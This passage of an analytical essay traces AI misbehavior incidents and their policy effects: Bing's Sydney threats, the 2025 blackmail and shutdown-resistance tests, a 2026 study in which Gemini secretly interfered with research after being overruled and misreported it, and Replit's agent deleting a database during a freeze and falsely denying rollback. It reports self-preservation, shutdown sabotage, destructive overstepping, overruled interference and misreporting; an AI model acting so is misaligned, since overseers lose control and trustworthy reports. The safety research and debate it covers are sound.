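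People who accepted this explanation could still blame Microsoft. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found it "utterly bizarre" that the company had dropped the guardrails OpenAI had given ChatGPT, and called it disingenuous to describe the failures as a matter of tone. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* that Bing was not very dangerous and a poor example of the misaligned AI people should fear most. It did see the episode as a little evidence of how careful large companies would be when releasing AI systems.

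Zvi Mowshowitz was also more worried by the company than by the transcript. In *AI #1*, a long roundup written that week for readers new to AI risk, he said he thought the answer about the shadow self was a very good response to what Roose had asked for, and he compared Roose's technique to the way reporters get people to talk. He was alarmed that a firm as cautious as Microsoft had released such a product ten weeks after ChatGPT to get there first, and that nobody understood how these models worked inside well enough to control them.

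Few people seem to have thought the threats were a deliberate stunt. One LessWrong reader, who joined the waiting list because the chatbot sounded fun, wrote that the episode was probably not a viral marketing campaign but may have worked like one. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, called his conversation with Sydney "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". Microsoft noted with some pleasure that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment". The company evidently gained from the attention, but it also cut conversations to five turns, which annoyed many of the people who enjoyed them and would have been an odd decision if the threats were part of the advertising.

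In 2022 Roose had scorned a claim by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that one of the company's models was sentient. After his own two hours with the chatbot, Roose had trouble sleeping, and he feared that such systems would learn to persuade users to do destructive things. On this view, a chatbot can be dangerous without having a mind, because the danger depends on how people react to it. O'Brien's experience suggests that knowing how the technology works protects people only partly.

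The argument about control took place mostly on LessWrong. On February 15 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) collected the screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was mainly surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the chatbot. He also raised a hypothesis he called scary, that hostile and self-protective behavior might be harder to remove from larger models. An earlier paper he had worked on found that larger models more often expressed a wish to gain resources or keep their goals.

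The AI researcher John Wentworth replied that "misaligned" was probably the wrong word. He argued that a sentence such as "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" is no evidence about whether anything inside the model is planning a killing. Evidence of that, he said, would be text that actually got someone killed, or text the model had optimized to do so. Hubinger answered that he had meant only that the chatbot did not do what its makers presumably wanted. He was clearly right in that sense, since Sydney's leaked rules required it to be positive and avoid controversy, and we call its hostility misbehavior for the same reason.

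Other readers of the post thought Wentworth's distinction would not stay reassuring for long. One imagined a future model that could send requests over the internet. If it wrote that it was thinking about ways to kill someone, its next action would depend partly on that sentence, even if it had only been playing a part. Another noted that engineers were already connecting language models to robots, so that the model wrote a plan in words and other software carried it out. These readers were guessing in 2023, but they identified a lack of tools as Sydney's main limitation.

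The probable cause matters for Hubinger's scary hypothesis. If Microsoft left out RLHF, Sydney shows how a model behaves without a known remedy, and it is weak evidence that the remedy fails on larger models. One reader found this somewhat reassuring. Gwern did not, because he thought it showed that a large company would ignore an explicit warning from the people who had built the model. The response to Sydney also prompted his later remark that whether an event counts as a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than a fact about the event.

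Even people who expected AI to become dangerous disagreed about whether Sydney was evidence of that danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky put more emphasis on the competition between AI companies than on the chatbot's threats. In a *TIME* essay on March 29, 2023, calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, he quoted Nadella's line about making Google dance as a sign that the industry was not serious. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, answered "yes and no" to whether Sydney's behavior was a first sign of the dangers he had written about. He thought the chatbot was more likely acting out a familiar kind of story than pursuing aims of its own. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* was less hesitant about treating the behavior as a warning.

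### From Sydney to politicians

Some politicians were already interested in chatbots before Sydney. In January 2023, Ted Lieu, who would later introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, called for a federal AI agency in an essay for *The New York Times*. The same month, he introduced a House resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written at his request. Any account of Sydney's effect has to separate it from the attention ChatGPT was already getting.

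The clearest political use of the episode came from Canada. In late February, Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of the Canadian parliament, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, published *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* They described Sydney's threats and its declaration of love to Roose, and complained that Microsoft had released it "likely with prior knowledge of disturbing incidents". They warned readers not to laugh at the story as they had at Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it produced racist messages. Far more people were using the new systems, they wrote, and Microsoft was now racing Google.

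They settled on letting research continue under rules while governments paused large-scale releases, such as offering an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people. They had also considered leaving companies alone or banning the research altogether. They modeled their chosen approach on medicine, where a company tests a drug on a few people and needs evidence of safety before it can go further, and a similar rule for AI would have applied directly to Microsoft.

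Sydney is an important part of their argument, though they also cite plagiarism, misinformation and the machine-written stories that had forced a science fiction publisher to stop taking submissions because there were so many. Nothing came of the proposal. Canada's government had already introduced an AI bill in June 2022, which died in parliament in January 2025.

US senators wrote to AI companies that spring, mainly about content and cybersecurity rather than chatbots' disobedience. On March 21 Michael Bennet asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Snap how they would protect children from harmful chatbots, drawing his main examples from Snapchat's My AI. In April Mark Warner asked companies how secure their systems were against attack and misuse.

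The pause letter of March 2023 looks much more like a response to Sydney. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also asked for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk and many AI researchers, and the total later passed 30,000. The letter criticized a race to build AI systems so powerful that even the people who make them cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

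The letter names neither Bing nor Sydney, though that sentence could describe Sydney. It sets its limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on March 14, and is mainly concerned with propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might outnumber and replace people. Some accounts linked the letter to Sydney anyway. Murray (2023), an article from the University of California, mentioned ChatGPT's success, then the chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife, then the letter. Signatories also had their own reasons. Marcus, who had written about Sydney a month before, said he had signed because of misinformation and expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 election a "train wreck", as reported in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023).

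Sydney may have led more people to sign the letter and made the claim about control seem less far-fetched, but the letter would very probably have existed without Sydney. No major developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

On May 16 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. The three witnesses were Marcus, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes the senators' opening remarks. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a copy of his own voice. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation as harms people had already seen, and described mass unemployment as perhaps his biggest nightmare. Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier,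 because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness", and asked whether it would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Dick Durbin said that Congress was not designed for rapid changes in technology and would have to scramble to keep up.

None of their opening statements mentioned Bing or Sydney. Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, which would have covered much of what went wrong at Microsoft, but he presented these requirements as lessons from social media. Senator Josh Hawley's office emphasized elections and company liability in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one.

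The European Union went furthest, but its actions are the hardest to attribute to Sydney. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft that regulated particular uses of AI and barely covered models that people could use for almost anything. Member states' governments added provisions on these general-purpose systems in their version of December 2022, two months before Bing's launch. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent for the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for duties on developers of what it called foundation models.

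Sydney may have had a small, indirect influence on the members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, if it strengthened the pause letter. In their reply to the letter, published in April 2023, they shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist claims and called for an international summit on powerful AI. The final act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control. The act does not mention Bing. Europe would almost certainly have regulated these models without Sydney, since the governments had already started on general-purpose systems and ChatGPT had a hundred million users.

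### A story people kept telling

By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had largely replaced Bing in accounts of the year. Halpern began her review with ChatGPT, which she credited with making the world aware of the promise and dangers of AI. She introduced Bing as one of several products that followed it.

People who worked with language models remembered Sydney better, and some remembered it fondly. In August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". That November Willison looked back on the launch in *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), which he subtitled "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". The subtitle is darker than his reaction at the time, when he found the screenshots hilarious. Gwern reported in 2024 that people were seeing Sydney-like characters in newer systems, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, and he thought both might have learned the character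 from the Sydney chats.

In August 2025 Anthropic opened an account of its research on the "personality" of language models with Sydney's declarations of love and threats of blackmail. It also cited Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which had called itself "MechaHitler" that July. The researchers were looking for ways to measure and prevent such shifts in personality. By then Sydney had become a standard example of a technical problem, and campaigners were using it too.

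### Sydney and the five questions

| Question | Answer for Sydney |
|---|---|
| Did the public name the system's own conduct as the problem? | Yes, though many people found it funny and others mainly blamed Microsoft |
| Did lawmakers cite the event? | Rempel Garner did; the senators' opening statements in May 2023 did not |
| Did their proposals postdate it? | Hers did, but the EU's work on general-purpose models had already begun |
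| Do the proposals bind frontier developers? | Hers would have stopped mass releases, and the EU's act binds developers of the most capable models |
| Were the proposals enacted? | Hers was not; the EU's was, for reasons that had little to do with Sydney |

The Sydney episode had publicity, a named company to blame and vivid quotations, including the chatbot's declarations of love, yet it had almost no traceable effect on law. This must be partly because it hurt nobody and Microsoft seemed to have dealt with it in ten days. Its influence is also hard to measure because ChatGPT was giving politicians so many other worries, from jobs to elections, that a senator who wanted to regulate AI did not need to cite Sydney.

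Hubinger and Rohin Shah had expressed the hope in 2022 that a warning would change how companies behave, and Microsoft's response is a better test of that hope. The company acted quickly and without any legal order, limiting the length of conversations. But it kept the product running and began to relax the limit within days, and there is little sign that Sydney slowed the race with Google that had produced it.

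## The blackmail and shutdown tests of 2025

Sydney could threaten people but had no way to carry out its threats. By 2025, developers were selling models as agents that could read a company's email and run commands on its computers. Safety researchers wanted to know what an agent would do if it learned that someone planned to switch it off. Newspapers reported two results that May. In one test, a model blackmailed an engineer at an invented company to stop him from replacing it. In the other, models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Both are cases of elicited misbehavior, and developers have since replaced the models involved.

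### The engineer's affair

Anthropic published the blackmail result on May 22, 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a long report on the model's abilities and safety released alongside the model. The researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's email. According to Fortune (2025), the model learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

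Anthropic designed the test so that Claude Opus 4 could only accept its replacement or try blackmail. According to the system card, when the model had more options, it preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people deciding whether to replace it.

In June Anthropic followed this with a study of sixteen models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave the rates for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers concluded that the problem was not specific to one company's approach.

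The scenario could include a company's plan to replace the model, a conflict between the company's aims and the goal in the model's instructions, or both. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, wrote that either was enough by itself to produce harmful conduct. A wish to survive cannot explain that conduct in the runs with only a conflict of goals, since nobody was threatening the model. It fits the runs with only a threat of replacement better. When the researchers told models not to endanger people or misuse personal information, the models blackmailed less often but did not stop.

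The most extreme version put the executive's life in danger. The model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved him, and most models canceled it in at least half their runs. Willison picked out the three exceptions: Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%, GPT-4.5 Preview at 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at zero. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and thought its combination of events was even less likely than that in the blackmail scenario.

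The researchers also checked whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it suspected a test, by sorting its runs according to what it had written in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had written that it was in an evaluation. We would expect the reverse if the model had simply been playing along with an obvious fiction. But this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers did not control which runs the model would treat as real. A model that has written "this is real" may also just be more absorbed in the fiction.

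### The math problems

Palisade Research, a California nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used a much more ordinary scenario. It asked models to solve a series of math problems on a computer, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script to shut the model down. A model could comply by making the request anyway and leaving the remaining problems unsolved. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

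In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the script, sometimes even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. A later paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade covered thirteen models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment of its kind. By his account, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

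Thorstad does not find those rates surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that a shutdown was more than an interruption. The tests in which Palisade told the models to comply are more informative. With that instruction in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that the models should comply even if it interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% only when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

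Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the test. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message. Palisade also tried putting them in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and found that models obeyed them less reliably there. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

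A team at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment, mainly with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter measure than Palisade's. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which Gemini complied immediately.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
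|---|---|
| A shutdown is coming (no guidance on what to do) | 7% |
| You may get a shutdown message, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The fourth condition is the most informative because it gave a model that valued its own survival the strongest reason to resist.

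The team also read Gemini's reasoning in the runs that failed. The model often wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its answers. In a third of the failures without advance guidance, and in 89% of the smaller number where the team had told it to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Sometimes it tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, when it needed to request the next problem.

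Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test gave little evidence of self-preservation. They saw a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to a result that neither the user nor the model was aiming at. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than theirs in their own setup, and they took this as more evidence that small changes in wording have large effects.

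One reader of the post thought its conclusion missed the point. AI safety researchers have long argued that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can resist being switched off just because it recognizes that it couldn't finish its work afterwards, even if it has no fear of death. On this view, Gemini had recognized this, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed it. The reader doubted that developers could keep adding instructions against every harmful action that happens to be useful for a goal. One of the researchers replied that they accepted the narrow version of this argument, in which a model resists because a shutdown would block its current task. But they no longer saw the test as evidence that training had given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

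Palisade's researchers largely agreed. They said they had never claimed to find a survival drive and also thought the models were trying to complete the task. The remaining dispute is about how reassuring the Google DeepMind result is. It is good evidence against the idea that the models fear death, but it is less reassuring about off switches, since someone stopping an agent in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. An agent that ignores a plain order to stop has misbehaved even if it was only trying to finish its task.

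### Objections and replies

The most thorough criticism came in July 2025 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many scientists thought a breakthrough was close. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and funding for the field collapsed.

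Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk making the same mistakes. In their view, the scenarios come from a small group of people who already expect AI to be dangerous, and who choose striking transcripts and describe them in words that suit a human schemer. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the danger seriously, and they do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

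The critics' main complaint about the blackmail study is that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. Anthropic had disclosed this in the study's supplementary material, and its researchers wrote that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. Both sides therefore agree that the 96% blackmail rate applies only to one scenario and doesn't show how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

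They disagree on whether such a result is still useful. The models could have chosen the harmless option of accepting replacement, but they mostly did not. Developers had trained these models to refuse harmful requests, so it was useful to learn that the training could fail in an agent under pressure. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defended the study on the day it appeared. It also suggested measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model toward drastic action, so that researchers can compare contrived prompts with the ones businesses write.

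David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the study irresponsible. He told Fox Business in 2026 that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" (*Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*). He said blackmail was the only logical result of the setup and the model was following a kind of instruction.

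He was roughly right about the number. Lynch had written in 2025 that he went through "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". When researchers search that hard for a behavior, finding it is very weak evidence of how common it is. But Lynch added that he was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other frontier model too. A trick that exploited weaknesses only Claude had would probably not have worked so well on the others. Palisade's result took much less searching. Its researchers said it came from about the second setup they tried.

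Sacks's claim that the model was only following instructions is less convincing. The prompts gave it a goal, a threat and compromising information, but nobody asked it to blackmail anyone, and some models did so even when the prompt included rules against it. He also said that a year had passed without any examples "in the wild". The closest case is the agent that shamed a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. That was unstaged coercion of a sort, but the agent was not trying to avoid a shutdown.

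Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that the models may have been playing a part. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, and whose audience can't infer from this how he behaves at home. The runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real are evidence against this explanation, though not conclusive. Anthropic later came close to accepting a version of the explanation. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". This resembles Gwern's worry that later models would learn from stories about Sydney.

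Comparing a model to an actor is misleading once it has tools, because its actions can then have real consequences. An agent playing a blackmailer at a real company can send a real email. Role-play may explain why a model does something harmful, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

Summerfield and colleagues also question the language that researchers and journalists use, such as the blackmail study's statement that models are "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They propose a test with an innocent cover story, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also lets it know that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two, yet the structure is much the same as an order to finish the problems combined with an order to shut down. Google DeepMind's experiment partly addresses this argument by testing the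 opposite change. Google DeepMind made the story more menacing by threatening to wipe the model, and compliance stayed at 100%.

Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, took a similar view of both tests and saw "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". This is close to the view that misbehavior is an engineering fault. Edwards was mainly arguing about motive, and a design flaw in an agent with access to a company's email can still be serious.

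Thorstad questions how far Palisade's results generalize to a catastrophe. He points out that they come from one task in one study, that the task involved no significant harm, that clearer instructions reduced resistance, and that the worst results came largely from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being less safe than its rivals. He suggests that the results from the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance. That is reasonable for the runs with explicit instructions, but it fits the runs without them poorly, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 in those runs.

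Many of these qualifications disappeared as the story spread. Live Science reported in its headline that models "might be developing a new 'survival drive'", which Palisade denies having claimed. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google Cloud, told Fox Business that every model in Anthropic's study had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the models access to the email. Her version suggests a break-in, which would in some ways be more alarming.

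### Retraining, and the models of 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes what the company did about the blackmail. Anthropic had considered two explanations. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the tendency might have come from the raw model and this later training failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is mostly right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training used ordinary chat conversations and RLHF, with no examples of a model using tools, and this approach had been enough for chatbots but not for a model acting as an agent.

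Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to the tests, in which the model behaved well, only lowered its rate of misconduct across three staged tests from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples that looked nothing like the tests, in which the model gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, the company trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This makes some sense if stories about evil machines helped to cause the problem.

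Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is the clearest case so far of a warning changing a developer's behavior, as Hubinger and Shah had hoped, and no law required the change. Anthropic says the new procedures are now standard for its models.

The perfect score is limited evidence of safety, however. Willison reproduced a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for an expanded set of these tests, because the model had often written that it was being tested and the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test and got its rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A model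 can learn to pass a well-known test without becoming safer in general. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own.

By the summer of 2026, researchers were looking for different failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to affect what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. Some of these cases were misbehavior in the strict sense, while others were closer to misuse because the model was going along with a harmful request.

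In one scenario, an agent was working on research at an AI company, where the project leader had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. In one case, it reported that the work had gone normally and admitted the interference only under detailed questioning. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, but most sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and said so.

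The paper warns against ranking models by these figures. Each model was run only 20 times in the scenario, which was developed partly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models may have scored low only because the scenario had not been adapted to them. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It concealed its interference about as often in those runs as in the rest, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

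The newer study addresses several objections to the older one. Its agents had more than two options, the researchers published their transcripts, and they separated interference that a model hid from interference it admitted. It is still a search for failures in imaginary companies. Together with the retraining results, it suggests that developers can largely remove a specific behavior once they know about it, but that researchers who look elsewhere will find others.

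### Congress and California

The blackmail test came up in Congress within days of the sixteen-model study. On June 25, 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning about a rogue AI army. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about other research on models that behave normally for months before turning harmful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts these exchanges and quotes a description of the hearing as the most serious discussion of human-level AI that Congress had yet held.

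Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, was one of the witnesses. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right. The first point suited the committee's subject better than the second. The committee had no power to write legislation, so Dunn's question could put the test on the record but could not lead directly to a bill.

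The transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025) lists Representative Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu thirteen months later, among the members present. He was in the room when a colleague raised the subject, though that is little evidence that the exchange influenced the bill.

California was further along. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on June 17, 2025, less than a month after the blackmail test became public. It said the evidence behind worries about loss of control had grown since its March draft, and it mentioned deceptive behavior in recent models from several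 companies. SB 53 was a bill to put the report's recommendations into law.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on September 11, lists experiments in which models had evaded human oversight. It calls the Claude 4 blackmail test "even more troubling" than the others. The committee notes that all of this happened in research settings and that experts disagree about the risk, but it does not mention how few options the model had.

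The analysis is more misleading about an older test. It describes GPT-4 as trying to hire a person on the website TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Two months before the analysis, Summerfield and colleagues had pointed out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not use the web. Legislators who relied on the analysis would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

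SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth doesn't, and covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" (enacted text, quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). The deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

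Neither of the 2025 results would therefore be reportable, and neither fits the description very well. Blackmail is an open threat, and a model can disable a shutdown script without deceiving anyone. The clause more closely describes an experiment that Apollo Research published in December 2024, which the committee's analysis also cites. In that experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor.

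The drafters were concerned about models acting on their own even earlier, since SB 1047 had already treated some autonomous behavior as a reportable safety incident. So the tests of 2025 probably did not create the fourth category. Research of this kind does seem to have affected the category's limits, because nobody would think of exempting such tests without knowing that researchers run them. Without the exemption, a developer would have to file a report whenever its own testers succeeded in eliciting the behavior. The blackmail test mattered more as an argument for the bill than as an influence on its text.

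| Question | Answer for the blackmail and shutdown tests |
|---|---|
| Did the public name the system's own conduct as the problem? | Many headlines did; critics blamed the researchers' scenarios |
| Did lawmakers cite the event? | Yes, Dunn in Congress and a committee in California cited the blackmail test |
| Did their proposals postdate it? | Only in part: SB 53 dates from January 2025, but legislators were still amending it in September |
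| Do the proposals bind frontier developers? | Yes |
| Were the proposals enacted? | SB 53 was, though it probably would have passed without the tests |

Legislators also weakened SB 53 in the months after the blackmail headlines. The committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. To satisfy opponents, legislators then removed its requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm. Anthropic, which had publicized its own model's blackmail, supported the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it or asked for changes. Campaigners still use both tests in public appeals, but the tests do not seem to have given the bill's supporters enough leverage in Sacramento to keep the stricter version.

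## Replit's coding agent and the Moltbook forum

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's company database after he had told it to stop making changes. Critics could object that researchers had staged the blackmail and shutdown tests, but this incident was not staged. Six months later, posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, led some people to think that thousands of agents were plotting in public. Most people came to see the database deletion as a product fault and the Moltbook posts as hype. There is good support for both explanations, but each is incomplete.

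### The deleted database

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. He was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts and posted about his progress on X.

On the ninth day, after more than 100 hours of work, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

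SaaStr traces the deletion to database queries that came back empty, after which the agent ran destructive commands. Replit's design made this possible because the app used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized, and because the freeze was only an instruction in the chat. SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent then falsely wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin could not roll back to an earlier one. The data was recoverable, but this claim could have led Lemkin to lose it permanently. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that Lemkin restored the data himself, while a Fast Company article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

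According to *Thousands of data records deleted*, the agent had also invented a database of 4,000 people, produced false reports and manipulated software tests, and Lemkin said on a podcast that it had "lied on purpose". SFist describes the invented users and reports as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but Tom's Hardware places Lemkin's complaints about fake data before the deletion.

The agent's claim about recovery may have been an ordinary error. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and language models often give plausible answers even when they lack the information they need. The claim also made the loss sound worse than it was, which makes a cover-up seem unlikely. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, noting that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including its effect on databases, and that he seemed to have relied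 on the model's answer instead.

Many headlines quoted the agent's confession that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure". The confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Lemkin had practically supplied the answer by asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Even before the deletion, he had found lies or half-truths in an apology email the agent wrote at his request. Sydney had made up a team of engineers when Roose asked who built it, and there is no better reason to believe this agent's account of its state of mind.

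Lemkin had repeatedly ordered a freeze, and the agent made changes anyway. The evidence for this doesn't depend on the agent's confession. Breaking the freeze counts as misbehavior under the definition used for the other cases, whether or not the agent meant to deceive him afterwards.

### An apology and a new database

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20, two days after Lemkin announced the deletion. He called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. SaaStr describes the changes that Replit announced within 72 hours:

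| Problem | Replit's change |
|---|---|
| The agent could reach live data | Separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the first by default |
| The agent ignored the freeze | A planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code but not alter it |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | Access to Replit's documentation, and restoration with one click |

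These changes were substantial, and Replit later made the separation of databases standard for new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Lemkin had the most reason to keep complaining, but he was largely satisfied within days. SaaStr gave the company "kudos (mostly)", and SFist reported that he was still using the product.

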